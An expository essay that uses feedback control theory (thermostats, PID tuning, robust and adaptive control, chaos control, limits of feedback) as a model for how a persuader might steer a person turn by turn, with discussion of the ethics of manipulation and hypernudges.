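# Feedback control of poorly modeled systems as a model of interactive manipulation

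## What would it mean to steer a person by feedback?

Feedback control keeps a machine or process on target by measuring what it does and correcting it along the way. A household thermostat is the standard example. When set to 20°C, it turns the heating on if the room falls below that temperature and off if the room rises above it. It works without a weather forecast, a figure for the wall insulation or a prediction of when someone will leave a door open, because its thermometer measures the room's temperature whatever caused the change.

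A salesperson who watches a customer's face works in a similar way. The salesperson starts by describing a car's engine, sees the customer frown, and moves on to safety. The customer leans in, so the salesperson stays with safety for a while. The salesperson didn't have to predict that this customer would dislike talk of horsepower. More generally, could someone lead another person to a chosen belief or decision by reading their responses turn by turn, without being able to forecast what they will say or do? If so, the persuader may need a much less detailed understanding of the person than one who depends on forecasts.

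### The parts of a control loop

Control engineers call the system they want to control the plant, whether it is a room, an aircraft or a chemical reactor. The plant's state is its condition at a given moment, its output is the part of that condition that a sensor measures, and its input is whatever the controller does to it. The controller acts to bring the output *y* to a target value *r*. The error is the difference between them, *e* = *r* − *y*, so a room at 17°C with the dial at 20°C has an error of 3 degrees. Anything other than the controller that changes the plant's state, such as a cold wind, is a disturbance.

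An open-loop controller follows a plan fixed in advance, regardless of the results. For example, a heater on a timer runs from six to eight every morning whether the room is freezing or stifling. In a closed loop, each input depends on the measured results of earlier ones. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from a textbook on feedback, describes the basic loop as sensing, computation and actuation, with corrections based on the gap between actual and desired values. In *Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1948) illustrated the need for the loop with a railway signal tower. A signalman who pulls a lever and assumes that the switch has moved may cause a wreck, because the switch may have frozen. Every switch and signal therefore sends its actual position back to the tower, and the signalman acts on that information.

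The same terms carry over to a conversation.

| Term | Heated room | Sales conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The thermostat | The salesperson |
| Plant | The room | The customer |
| State | The air temperature | The customer's beliefs and intentions |
| Measured output | The thermometer reading | Replies, questions, facial expressions |
| Input | Heat | The next message |
| Target value | 20°C | The salesperson's aim: a firm intention to buy |
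| Error | Degrees above or below the setting | How far the customer still seems to be from buying |
| Disturbance | Wind, an open door | A friend's warning, a rival's offer |

The fit is looser in some rows than in others. A thermometer reading is nearly equal to the air temperature, but a customer's reply is only evidence of what they believe, since they may nod out of politeness or frown because of a headache. The salesperson also can't put a number on the error, but may not need one. A simple thermostat acts only on whether the room is too cold or too warm, and a persuader who can tell "closer" from "further away" has the same kind of signal. A bigger difference is that the customer has their own aims and can steer the salesperson too.

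A printed leaflet is open-loop persuasion. Its writer may have tested it on other readers, but the text doesn't change when this reader scoffs. Researchers call this a static message, and it is the natural comparison for a conversation.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defends stretching the vocabulary this far, pointing out that a schoolteacher or a political party can be in control without the physical interventions that engineering definitions require. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, through a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention that has enough capacity to cope with disturbances. This conceptual proposal leaves open whether a conversation behaves like a controlled plant, but the word "reliably" sets a useful standard. A persuader who shifts an audience's average opinion by a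 few points has influenced people, but to control them the persuader would have to bring most of them to a chosen opinion and bring them back when something else changed their minds.

### Three things that "prediction" can mean

Someone who claims to predict a person may mean any of three kinds of knowledge. An individual forecast is a prediction of what one person will say or do, for example that Maria will refuse the first offer and accept the second. A crude model is rough knowledge of how people in general respond, for example that most buyers become more willing to buy when the price drops. A reading of the present state is an estimate of where the person stands now, based for example on Maria having gone quiet since the price came up.

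Wiener's wartime work shows how the three fit together. By the start of the Second World War, aircraft flew at a sizable fraction of the speed of anti-aircraft shells, so a gunner had to aim where the plane was going to be. Wiener and his partner Julian Bigelow studied how to build a device that would forecast the plane's path. A pilot under fire could zigzag, but too sharp a turn would knock him unconscious or break up the plane. The controls also took time to act, and under the strain of combat he would probably fly as he had trained to fly. The predictor applied a rule, derived from the statistics of many similar flights, to the plane's recent track. In the terms above, the track supplied the reading, and the record of other flights supplied the general model, which was much less crude than a salesperson's. Together they yielded an individual forecast.

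The gunner needed that forecast because a shell cannot change course once fired. In conversation, each message commits a persuader to little, the reply comes within seconds, and the next message can often repair the damage done by the last. A persuader who has only one attempt, such as a letter to a voter or a request that the person will either grant or refuse for good, needs a forecast as the gunner did. For cases in between, the question is whether a crude model and a good reading of the present state can replace the individual forecast.

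One of Wiener's examples suggests that feedback can sometimes replace much of the explicit knowledge a controller would otherwise need. A person who picks up a pencil does not know which muscles to contract, and even an anatomist could hardly do it by willing each contraction in turn. The person wills the result, and the nervous system guides the movement by continually registering how far the pencil is from being picked up and reducing that gap at each stage. Patients who have lost the sense of where their limbs are, and who have no visual or other substitute for it, cannot complete the movement. The analogy is limited, though, because the nervous system has had years of practice with the same hand, while a persuader may be meeting the customer for the first time.

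Reading a stranger may itself require little theory. Wiener imagined himself in the woods with a man whose language he did not speak. He expected to learn before long what seemed important to the man by watching for moments of emotion or interest and following the man's glance.

The line between a crude model and a forecast is not sharp. A persuader who believes that buyers soften when the price drops, and sees that this buyer has just balked at the price, can form an expectation about this buyer. It is a weak expectation that covers only the next turn and would apply equally to anyone else who had balked, and if it is wrong, the persuader has usually lost only a turn. An individual forecast has to draw on what sets this person apart, and a plan based on it may run for many turns before anyone discovers that the forecast was wrong.

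A controller can also learn to predict a system by interacting with it. Wiener described a fight between a mongoose and a cobra, though he warned that he could not guarantee his interpretation. The mongoose feints, the snake strikes, and the mongoose dodges. The feints come earlier and earlier relative to the strikes, until the mongoose bites while the cobra is stretched out and unable to recover. The mongoose starts by reacting and comes to anticipate this particular snake's timing. A persuader in a long relationship might likewise learn to predict the other person, and it would then be misleading to credit the later successes to feedback alone.

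### Persuasion and manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts into three families, which define manipulation as bypassing a person's reason, tricking the person into a faulty belief or emotion, or applying pressure that falls short of coercion. In an influential version of the bypassing account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The standard objection is that nagging and guilt trips count as manipulation even though they are plain to see. Interactive manipulation here means steering a person, covertly or openly, by adjusting to their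 responses in ways that bypass or exploit their judgment.

Feedback alone does not make an influence manipulative. A good teacher also watches for frowns and changes the explanation. But the philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so that a bad reason can serve as well as a good one. A feedback loop that registers only movement toward its target also treats good and bad reasons alike if they work equally well. The encyclopedia entry describes an algorithm that tries out variations in a platform's content and notifications and keeps whichever ones raise purchases, votes or time spent. Such an algorithm could settle on tactics that anyone would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. Some philosophers would deny that this is manipulation, because nobody intended the result. Others would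 blame a designer who took too little care.

Most experiments measure persuasion. Researchers record whether a belief or choice changed, but rarely whether the change came through the person's judgment or bypassed it, so the results bear on manipulation only indirectly. If reading a person's replies helps a persuader choose an effective true argument, it may also help them choose an effective false one, but that would need separate evidence.

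### From cybernetics to the hypernudge

The idea that feedback might work on people is as old as the general theory of feedback. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* recounts that Wiener coined the word "cybernetics" in 1947 from the Greek for "steersman". He meant the new science to cover both animals and machines. In his 1948 book, he described how advertisers and political parties used radio ratings, straw votes and opinion samplings to find which mixture of messages would sell a newspaper or a candidate. In control terms, these surveys are slow sensors that measure crowds rather than individuals. Wiener thought the "merchants of lies" were still far from getting everything they wanted, because the average person is reasonably intelligent about matters that come to their direct attention.

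Wiener had wider doubts about applying his methods to society. He argued that precise science had succeeded where the observer hardly disturbs the thing observed, whereas social scientists constantly disturb what they study and have only short runs of data. An investigation of the stock market, for example, is likely to upset the market. These doubts are a stronger objection to forecasting than to feedback, because a persuader wants to cause the disturbance that spoils a scientist's data, and a closed loop measures the effects of its own interventions. Short runs of data are a problem for both, since a persuader also needs data to learn which messages move people in which direction.

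Wiener did not regard feedback between people as sinister in itself. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he protested against organizations in which all orders come from above and none return. He wanted the people at the bottom to have a way to affect the people at the top.

In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) describes a feedback channel that serves the party in control. A nudge, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized the term, is a feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably shifts their behavior without forbidding any option or much changing their financial incentives. Placing fruit in front of the chocolate cake is one example. Yeung also counts a speed hump as a nudge, but a blunt one, because it slows an ambulance as much as a reckless driver. She contrasts it with Google Maps navigation. If a driver ignores a suggested turn, there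 is no penalty, and the software works out a new suggestion from the car's new position. Yeung calls this second kind of nudge, which is continually updated with data about its target, a hypernudge.

Yeung's account is explicitly cybernetic. Scholars already analyzed regulation as a control system with three components: gathering information, setting standards and changing behavior. Yeung argues that in a hypernudge, all three run continuously in one loop. The system reshapes a person's choices in response to their behavior and surroundings and to trends across the population, and the data also go back to the designer for other uses. The personal data can show the person's present state and the population data can provide a general model, so two of the three kinds of knowledge have a clear place in the design. Unlike a salesperson, one such system can also act on millions of people at once.

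Google Maps is a gentler case than the ones that worry Yeung because the driver chooses the destination, whereas in a manipulative loop someone else sets the target. It also predicts where traffic will build up, so it doesn't rely on feedback alone. Yeung likewise describes commercial systems that are said to offer predictive insight into the habits and preferences of the people they target. She calls hypernudges extremely powerful, but her article is a legal and political critique that doesn't measure their effects, so it can't show how powerful they would be with feedback but no forecasts.

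## How does feedback control a poorly understood system?

A hotel shower shows in simple numbers how feedback copes with a plant that nobody has modeled well. A guest finds the water 10°C too cold. The tap has marks around it, but the guest does not know how many degrees of warming each mark brings. That number, *b*, is the plant's gain. For every degree of error, the guest moves the tap by *k* marks, waits for the water to settle, feels it and adjusts again. An error of *e* degrees therefore leads to an adjustment of *ke* marks, which warms the water by *bke* degrees and leaves

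*e*(next) = *e* − *bke* = (1 − *bk*)*e*.

Each adjustment, or turn of the loop, multiplies the error by the same factor, 1 − *bk*. Suppose the guest estimates that each mark changes the temperature by about one degree and so sets *k* = 1. If the true value of *b* is between 0.5 and 1.5, the factor is between 0.5 and −0.5, and the size of the error at least halves every turn. After five turns, at most 1/32 of the error remains, or about 3%. In the table, a minus sign means that the water is too hot.

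| | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error at the start | 10° | 10° | 10° |
| After turn 1 | 5° | 0° | −5° |
| After turn 2 | 2.5° | 0° | 2.5° |
| After turn 3 | 1.25° | 0° | −1.25° |
| After turn 5 | 0.3° | 0° | −0.3° |
| Open-loop plan, for good | 5° | 0° | −5° |

The guest in the last row makes the same guess, turns the tap by 10 marks, and steps in without ever checking the water. If *b* is really 0.5, half of the error is never corrected. The first guest started with the same crude model and did better only by measuring the result.

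The gain *b* can change from one turn to the next. As long as it stays between 0.5 and 1.5, each turn at least halves the remaining error. This matters for the analogy with persuasion because a customer may respond strongly to one message and weakly to another.

The error shrinks only if 1 − *bk* lies between −1 and 1, so *bk* must lie between 0 and 2. At exactly 2, the water swings from 10° too cold to 10° too hot and back forever. Above 2 the swings grow, and below 0, where the tap works backward, each correction adds to the error. A cautious guest could set *k* = 0.5, which works for any positive *b* below 4. But if *b* turned out to be 0.5, the error would shrink by only a quarter each turn, and reducing it to 3% of its original size would take about twelve turns instead of five.

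The example also assumes that the water stays at the temperature set by the last adjustment. A customer's opinion may drift back between messages, in which case the persuader also has to keep correcting for the drift.

### Black's amplifier

Telephone engineers in the 1920s had a similar problem with a plant whose gain they could not hold steady. Long lines needed many amplifiers in series. Their vacuum tubes varied with the battery voltage, and small variations in each amplifier added up to serious ones over the whole line. *Oral-History:Harold S. Black*, from the online engineering history archive ETHW, dates Black's solution, the negative feedback amplifier, to 1927. *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers* (Black, 1934) explains that he built an amplifier with far more gain than the line needed, about a hundred times more in voltage, and fed part of its output back to the input to cancel the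 excess gain.

Let *G* be the amplifier's own gain and *H* the fraction of the output that returns to the input, where the circuit subtracts it. For a signal *x* and an output *y*, the amplifier receives *x* − *Hy*, so *y* = *G*(*x* − *Hy*). Solving for *y* gives

*y* = *G* / (1 + *GH*) × *x*.

The product *GH* is the loop gain. When it is much larger than 1, *y* is very close to *x*/*H* and barely depends on *G*. With *G* = 10,000 and *H* = 0.01, for example, the circuit multiplies the signal by 99.0. If the tubes deteriorate and *G* falls by half, to 5,000, the circuit still multiplies the signal by 98.0. More generally, feedback divides the effect of a small percentage change in *G* by 1 + *GH*.

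Black's measurements fit the theory. When he raised the supply voltage from 240 to 260 volts, the gain of an amplifier with feedback varied by less than 0.01 decibels, or about 0.1%. He gave a figure of about 0.7 decibels, or 8%, for a conventional amplifier of comparable size. A field trial with seventy feedback amplifiers in series also went well.

Feedback gives no such protection against errors in the feedback path. If *H* changes by 1%, the output changes by about 1%, however large *G* is. Black could build that path from passive components, without tubes. In other loops, the sensor is part of the feedback path, so the controller can use a rough model of the plant but needs accurate measurements. A guest whose numb hand makes the water seem 2° warmer than it is will end up with water 2° too cold, however well the loop works. By the same reasoning, a persuader could tolerate misjudging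 how strongly a customer responds, but misjudging the customer's current attitude would cause a lasting error.

High gain can also make a loop unstable. Black's amplifiers could "sing", or oscillate on their own, if the signal returned with the wrong timing. He called preventing this "far from a simple proposition" because he had to control the timing even at frequencies well outside the range that the telephone line used. The shower loop cannot use high gain, since *bk* has to stay below 2. It becomes precise by accumulating corrections, each of which starts from where the last one left the tap.

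### The three terms of PID control

The shower error went to zero because nothing else was changing the water's temperature. Now suppose the hot tank is running down, so the water cools by 1° every turn. With *b* = 0.5 and *k* = 1, the water settles at 2° too cold. Each turn, the guest moves the tap by 2 marks, which adds 1° and offsets the 1° lost.

Ziegler and Nichols (1942), in *Optimum Settings for Automatic Controllers*, called this kind of leftover error an offset. Their controllers used air pressure to move a valve, while a pen recorded the result on a chart. A controller that responds only to the present error has one valve position for zero error. If the process needs a different position, the controller can hold it only while there is an error, so the pen stays off target. On their test process, a lasting change that required raising or lowering the air pressure by 2.8 psi left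 the pen 0.56 inches off target when the controller was set to change the pressure by 5 psi per inch of error. Doubling the setting would have halved the offset, but at 10 psi per inch the process oscillated indefinitely.

PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative control, adds two terms to deal with this. In the standard form, which Hägglund and Guzmán, in *Give us PID controllers and we can control the world*, also use, the controller's output is

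*u* = *K* × (*e* + accumulated error / *T* + *D* × rate of change of *e*),

where *K*, *T* and *D* are settings that the engineer chooses. Nicolas Minorsky first combined the three terms in 1922, for an automatic ship-steering system for the US Navy.

The proportional term, *e*, is the shower guest's rule: the larger the present error, the larger the correction.

The integral term adds up all past errors. It removes an offset because the sum, and the correction based on it, keeps changing as long as any error remains, so the loop can settle only when the error is zero. Suppose the guest, stuck at 2° too cold, starts adding one fifth of the running total of errors to each adjustment. The error falls to about 0.7° after five turns and 0.1° after ten. The total levels off at 10, and a fifth of that is the 2 marks per turn that exactly offset the tank. The guest reaches this number without knowing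 how much the tap changes the temperature, how fast the tank is cooling, or that there is a tank. The same rule would have corrected for any other steady cause of error, as long as the tap had enough range. Ziegler and Nichols, who called the term "automatic reset", warned that it makes the loop less stable and its oscillations slower.

The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. If the error is shrinking quickly, the term reduces the correction before the output overshoots, and if the error is growing, it increases the correction immediately. The textbook *PID Controllers, 2nd Edition* describes this as anticipating the future. The error *e* plus *D* times its rate of change is a simple forecast of what the error will be after a time *D* if the present trend continues. When Ziegler and Nichols added the term to their test process and readjusted the other settings, the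 largest deviation fell by 71% and oscillations died out in half the time. On other processes it seemed "worse than useless". Huba, Zakova and Bistak note in their 2018 lecture slides, *Will the PID control survive within Industry 4.0?*, that engineers mostly switch it off because it is hard to tune and works poorly on noisy processes.

A salesperson can do something similar without a formula, by pressing harder when the customer seems far from buying, improving the offer after a long run of lukewarm replies, and easing off when the customer's interest is rising fast.

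### Choosing the settings by experiment

By the 1930s, many factories needed a practical way to choose these settings. *Development of the PID controller* (Bennett, 1993) estimates that manufacturers sold more than 75,000 automatic controllers in the United States between 1925 and 1935. Ziegler and Nichols thought that the average engineer had no time for the mathematics of control, so they offered an experiment instead. The engineer turns on only the proportional term and increases its strength until the process just sustains a small, steady oscillation. That strength is the ultimate sensitivity, *S*, and the time one oscillation takes is the period, *P*. Simple rules then give all the settings from *S* and *P*.

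| Terms in use | Proportional strength | Reset rate (integral) | Pre-act time (derivative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.5 *S* | none | none |
| Proportional and integral | 0.45 *S* | 1.2 / *P* | none |
| All three | 0.6 *S* | 2 / *P* | *P* / 8 |

In the shower, steady oscillation begins when *bk* = 2, so the ultimate setting is *k* = 2/*b*. Half of that is 1/*b*, which removes the whole error in one turn. The guest can therefore find the right setting for this tap without a model, by raising *k* until the temperature oscillates steadily and then halving it. Industrial processes respond with lags, so at half the ultimate sensitivity some error remained, and each swing was about a quarter as large as the one before.

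Ziegler and Nichols also described a gentler test. The engineer disconnects the controller, moves the valve once and records how the process responds. The engineer can then calculate the settings from just two numbers, the curve's steepest slope and its initial lag. On their test process, this method gave a sensitivity of 5 psi per inch, half the ultimate sensitivity of 10 that they had found by the first method.

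Later controllers could run such tests themselves. *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 1987) describes an auto-tuner that temporarily acts like a thermostat, switching the process input between fixed high and low values depending on the sign of the error. The process starts to oscillate at close to its critical period. If the input swings by *d* on either side of its middle value and the output by *a*, the ultimate sensitivity is roughly 4*d*/(π*a*). The auto-tuner then calculates the PID settings and switches to normal control. It only has to time the oscillations and measure their amplitude, and in Åström's experience more elaborate estimation methods brought little improvement.

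PID control dominates industry. The International Federation of Automatic Control surveyed its industry committee, which had about 80 members, most of them with careers in industry. Of those who responded, 91% said that PID control had a high impact, and none said that it had little or no impact (IFAC, 2019). For model-predictive control, which uses an explicit model to plan several steps ahead, 62% reported a high impact. These are expert opinions about impact, so they don't show how many controllers of each kind are in use. Hägglund and Guzmán, who openly advocate PID control, say that it accounts for more than 90% of industrial control solutions.

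A more complicated controller may also add little. Hägglund and Guzmán describe a comparison by Soltesz and Cervin of PID control with linear controllers of unlimited complexity, on 124 stable processes of the kinds found in industry. Under the same safety margins, the complex controllers never reduced the accumulated error after a disturbance by more than 50% relative to PID. That is a real improvement, but a small one for so much added complexity. The comparison covered only stable, linear processes, so it may not apply to people, who may be neither stable nor linear.

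### Robust control: one setting for a whole range

Ziegler and Nichols noticed that a controller tuned perfectly for one operating condition could oscillate in another. They advised engineers to choose settings for the most difficult condition and accept slower control in the easier ones. Robust control makes this systematic. The designer first states a range within which the true plant must lie, then looks for a single fixed controller that works acceptably for every plant in that range, including the hardest to control.

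In the shower, a designer who knows the smallest and largest possible values of *b* can minimize the worst-case error by setting *k* = 2/(smallest + largest). Each turn then multiplies the size of the error by at most (largest − smallest)/(largest + smallest). A range of 0.5 to 1.5 gives *k* = 1 and the factor of one half in the first table. For a range of 0.1 to 1.9, *k* is still 1, but the worst-case factor rises to 0.9, and 59% of the error may remain after five turns. If *b* could be anything from 0.1 to 10, up to 90% may remain. The loop still converges in every case, but a wider range makes the worst case slower. Likewise, a persuader whose customers differ a hundredfold in responsiveness would have to be so gentle to avoid putting off the most sensitive that some of the others would hardly be swayed in a conversation of normal length.

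Feedback control tolerates less uncertainty about the timing of a system's response than about its strength. Åström expresses the limit in terms of phase, which is how far the output lags behind a regularly rising and falling input, measured so that a full cycle is 360°. Where the loop gain is high, uncertainty about the phase must be less than 90°. Beyond that, a correction may arrive so late that it reinforces the error, so the designer has to keep the loop gain below 1, which gives up most of the benefit of feedback at that frequency. Varying delays and mechanical resonances both cause this problem.

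### Adaptive control: learning the plant on the job

An adaptive controller reduces the uncertainty while it runs. In the shower, the guest starts with *k* = 1 and turns the tap by 10 marks. The water warms by only 5°, so each mark must add 0.5°. The guest changes *k* to 2 and turns the tap by another 10 marks, and the error is gone after two turns. With *k* fixed at 1, 3% of the error would have remained after five turns.

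Åström describes the general design as two loops. The inner loop is ordinary feedback. The outer loop measures the plant's inputs and outputs, estimates how the plant responds, and updates the inner loop's settings. In an indirect scheme, the outer loop estimates a model of the plant and calculates the settings from it, while in a direct scheme it estimates the settings themselves.

A direct scheme can find the right settings even with a wrong model. In one of Åström's examples, three unknown numbers describe the plant, but the controller estimates only one, using a simplified model that does not match the plant. If the estimate settles, it settles at the setting that minimizes the output's variance, even though the controller never obtains a true description of the plant.

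Proofs that direct adaptive schemes are stable rest on four assumptions. The designer must know how long the plant takes to respond, to within one cycle of the loop, and in which direction it responds. The controller's model must be at least as complex as the plant, and it must be possible to cancel the plant's behavior without corrections that keep growing. Åström calls the assumption about model complexity very restrictive, because engineers base almost all real controllers on models much simpler than the plants. He also notes the paradox that conditions strong enough to prove an adaptive controller stable often allow the designer to build a fixed robust one instead.

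Most adaptive controllers treat their current estimate as exact, but a more careful one accounts for the estimate's uncertainty. Let *m* be the estimate of *b* and *s* its standard deviation, which measures that uncertainty. The simple rule sets *k* = 1/*m*. A rule that minimizes the expected squared error one turn ahead sets *k* = *m*/(*m*² + *s*²). With *m* = 1 and *s* = 1, this cautious controller makes half the correction that the simple one would. Over a longer horizon, a larger action than the error calls for can be better, because the response will improve later estimates. Engineers call this probing, and a controller that balances it against immediate accuracy is a dual controller. A salesperson who suggests a price early, mainly to see how the customer reacts, is also probing. Engineers can calculate the best balance only for very simple plants.

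Engineers can also combine the robust and adaptive approaches. In *Adaptive Robust Control of Robot Manipulators*, Yao tested controllers on a two-jointed robot arm following a fast path with an unknown load. The controllers started with an estimate of 9 kg for a load of about 0.7 kg. In the combined design, a fixed robust part kept the error within a guaranteed limit while an adaptive part corrected the estimate. This design followed the path more accurately without using more effort. But the load was a missing number in an otherwise detailed model. Yao knew the arm's equations of motion, the maximum load and a limit on the friction, and nobody has equations like that for a customer.

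El Rifai (2009), in *Nonlinearly Parameterized Adaptive PID Control for Parallel and Series Realizations*, used a much cruder model. He simulated a plant that takes five variables to describe, but designed the controller as if two were enough. Starting from deliberately poor settings, a PID controller that adjusted itself clearly outperformed the same controller with fixed settings. He still had to assume that he knew the direction of the plant's response and that a two-variable model captured its main behavior.

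Neither approach has had nearly as much impact in industry as PID control. In the IFAC survey, 26% of respondents said robust control had had a high impact, and 18% said the same of adaptive control. Hägglund and Guzmán say adaptive control is rare partly because it is fragile in practice.

### Controlling a system that nobody can forecast

A system can be controllable even when it is impossible to forecast far ahead. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow quickly, so even a good model's forecasts soon go wrong. Suppose that any deviation from a desired path doubles at every step, but the controller's model has it growing by a factor of only 1.8. Starting from a deviation of 0.01, the model forecasts 3.6 after ten steps, while the true figure is 10.2. But if a controller uses the same model to cancel the deviation at every step, it subtracts 1.8 times the deviation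 it measured from a true growth of 2 times, which leaves a fifth of the measured deviation. After three steps, less than 1% of the original deviation remains. The model's error compounds over the ten steps of the forecast, whereas the controller measures the deviation again after each step and only has to be roughly right about the next one.

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, turned this idea into a general method. The motion of a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many periodic orbits, paths that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. All of them are unstable, so the system passes close to one, follows it briefly and moves away. The method is to pick one of these orbits, wait until the system comes near it, and then make a small change to an adjustable parameter, such as a voltage. The change is just large enough to put the system, at its next pass,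 on a line along which its own motion carries it toward the orbit. Because the correction is never exact, it has to be repeated at each pass.

It does not require the system's equations, but it does require a good deal of local knowledge:

- a long record of at least one measurable quantity, from which to find the orbits
- the position of the chosen orbit
- the directions in which the system moves toward and away from that orbit, and how fast
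- how far the orbit shifts when the parameter changes slightly

Ott and colleagues tested the method in computer simulations of the Hénon map, a short formula that generates chaotic sequences. They measured how long the system took to settle near the chosen orbit from 128 random starting points. On average, it took longer when they allowed only smaller corrections. When they added random noise, the system stayed near the orbit most of the time but occasionally burst away from it.

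Small corrections worked because the target was an orbit that the system already visited. The work did not include attempts to create very different behavior, which would have taken larger interventions. If people resembled such a system, a persuader using small nudges could hold someone in a frame of mind they already pass through, but could not give them an entirely new one. The method also depends on a record of the same system returning to nearly the same states many times under unchanged conditions, which a persuader who has just met a customer does not have.

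## What must a controller still know about the system?

In the shower example, a guest who misjudged the tap's gain by half still got comfortable water within a few turns. A mistake about direction does far more harm. Suppose the guest keeps *k* = 1 but the tap is fitted backward, so *b* = −0.5. Each turn now multiplies the error by 1.5. Water that starts 10° too cold is 15° too cold after one turn and almost 34° too cold after three, if the pipes can supply water that cold. The error shrinks only if *k* has the same sign as *b*, so no fixed *k* works for both a normal tap and a backward one.

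Feedback can make up for a lot of ignorance about a system, but control theorists have found several things a controller must still know. The most basic is the direction in which the system responds to its input, because if the controller has this wrong, its corrections will make the error larger. A persuader runs the same risk with any message that wins some people over and puts others off.

### Which way the system responds

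Åström's 90° limit on phase uncertainty also rules out strong fixed feedback when the direction of the response is unknown. A plant that accumulates its input, as the shower does, lags by 90° if its gain is positive and by 270° if it is negative, so the two cases are 180° apart.

In 1983, the control theorist Stephen Morse asked whether any controller could cope without knowing the sign. His plant was *dy/dt* = *ay* + *bu*, with a target of zero and with *a* and *b* both unknown. He conjectured that no controller built from ratios of polynomials could stabilize it for every *a* and every nonzero *b*. Roger Nussbaum proved him right the same year, but also found a controller of another kind that could:

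*u* = *y* θ² cos θ, where *dθ/dt* = *y*².

The quantity θ grows while *y* is nonzero. As it grows, the multiplier θ² cos θ alternates between positive and negative values in ever wider swings. The input pushes *y* toward zero when *b* cos θ is negative and away from zero when it is positive. Eventually a swing in the right direction is strong enough to bring *y* to zero, and θ and the multiplier stop changing.

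The drawback is that the controller pushes the wrong way for a time. The simplest case has *a* = 0, with *y* starting at 1 and θ at 0. If *b* = 1, the controller begins in the wrong direction, and *y* rises to 1.4 before it falls to zero. If *b* = −1, the controller begins in the right direction and brings *y* down to about 0.26. But θ is still growing, so the multiplier changes sign before *y* reaches zero, and *y* climbs to 6.4 before the next change of sign brings it back. Åström, who chose the starting conditions for his own simulation with some care, regards the rule as important in principle but not necessarily good in practice, because its actions can be "quite violent".

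A controller that estimates the gain can find the sign with less added error. The guest with the backward tap turns it by 10 marks, feels the water get 5° colder, and concludes that each mark removes half a degree. The error has grown to 15°, but turning the tap back by 30 marks removes all of it. A guest who suspects a problem can start with a single mark, which adds only half a degree of error. With noisier measurements, the test has to be larger or longer. Åström also simulated a dual controller, which balances immediate accuracy against learning, on a plant whose gain varied tenfold and changed sign partway through. The controller had little difficulty, and switched between caution and probing as the gain passed through zero.

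A controller doesn't need to know in advance which direction an action will move the system if it can try the action and recover from a mistake. In a conversation, this means the persuader must be able to tell a good reaction from a bad one, and a bad one must be reversible. A persuader who irritates a customer with a mild question about price can still try a different approach, but not if the customer walks out.

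### How unruly the system can be

Even with the direction known, a system may change too sharply for any controller to learn it in time. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, found the exact limit for one simple class of systems,

*y*(next) = *f*(*y*) + *u* + *w*.

Here *y* is the present output, *u* the input and *w* a disturbance of limited but unknown size. The function *f*, which determines where the system goes if left alone, is completely unknown. The controller may use any rule to choose *u* from the outputs observed so far.

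Xie and Guo measured the uncertainty by a slope bound, *L*. Roughly, two outputs that are a distance *x* apart lead to next outputs that are at most *Lx* plus a constant apart, where the constant allows for jumps. They proved that if *L* is below 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91, one feedback rule keeps the output bounded for every *f* in the class. If *L* is at or above that number, then for any feedback rule and any starting point, some *f* in the class will drive the output to arbitrarily large values. No single controller can then work for the whole class, although a designer who knew *f* could still cancel it.

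The threshold exists because the controller has to learn *f* quickly enough to keep the output from growing without bound. When the output lands somewhere new, the controller estimates *f* from the nearest earlier output. It then aims for the middle of the range the output has already visited, where its estimates are best. If the output has just overshot the old range by a distance *d*, the estimate can be wrong by as much as *Ld*. In the worst case, the next overshoot is therefore *Ld* minus half the width of the range visited so far. The table starts with a range 1 unit wide and an overshoot of 1, and ignores the disturbance.

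| | *L* = 2 | *L* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First overshoot | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 3 |
| Third | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Fourth | None: the output is back in the known range | 30.75 |

When *L* = 2, the known range widens faster than the errors grow, so the controller eventually stabilizes the system. When *L* = 4, each unexpected error leads to a larger one. The threshold between these outcomes is exactly 3/2 + √2.

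Xie and Guo showed that the threshold rises if the controller also knows that *f* has a certain symmetry, so that observing it at one point reveals its value at another. *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, a survey by Guo, covers more complicated systems, whose next output depends on several past outputs, and the threshold for these is lower. No controller can handle the whole class once *L* reaches about 1.8 with two past outputs, or about 1.4 with three. The survey also considers a system that runs continuously while the controller measures it only at intervals of length *h*. A controller exists if *Lh* is below about 1.39, and none exists if *Lh* is above 7.53, so a controller that takes less frequent measurements can handle less uncertainty. When the survey was written, nobody had settled the cases between those two values.

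In another of Guo's examples, the designer knows the shape of *f* but not its overall strength, a single number. Feedback still fails if *f* grows at least as fast as the fourth power of *y*. Random noise leaves a small error in even the best estimate of the missing number, and the system magnifies that error at each step. Without noise, the controller could work out the number and cancel *f* however fast it grew.

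The figure of 2.91 should not be applied to people, because an attitude on a scale from 1 to 7 cannot grow without bound, and Xie and Guo point out that stability is trivial for bounded functions. Their controller also has an advantage that no persuader has, since *u* is simply added to the output and its effect is therefore known exactly. The race itself is more relevant. A persuader who learns about someone only by provoking new reactions needs those reactions to resemble earlier ones closely enough to be useful. If a slightly different topic or tone brings out completely different behavior, the persuader can learn little from one turn about how the person will react in the next.

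### How much the controller has to measure

Other limits concern how much information passes around the loop. The psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby stated the earliest of them, the law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A disturbance and a regulator's response together determine the outcome. If any given response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, a regulator with *R* responses facing *D* disturbances cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *D*/*R*. A salesperson with 4 replies for 12 objections would get at least 3 different results, and would need 12 replies to get the same result every time.

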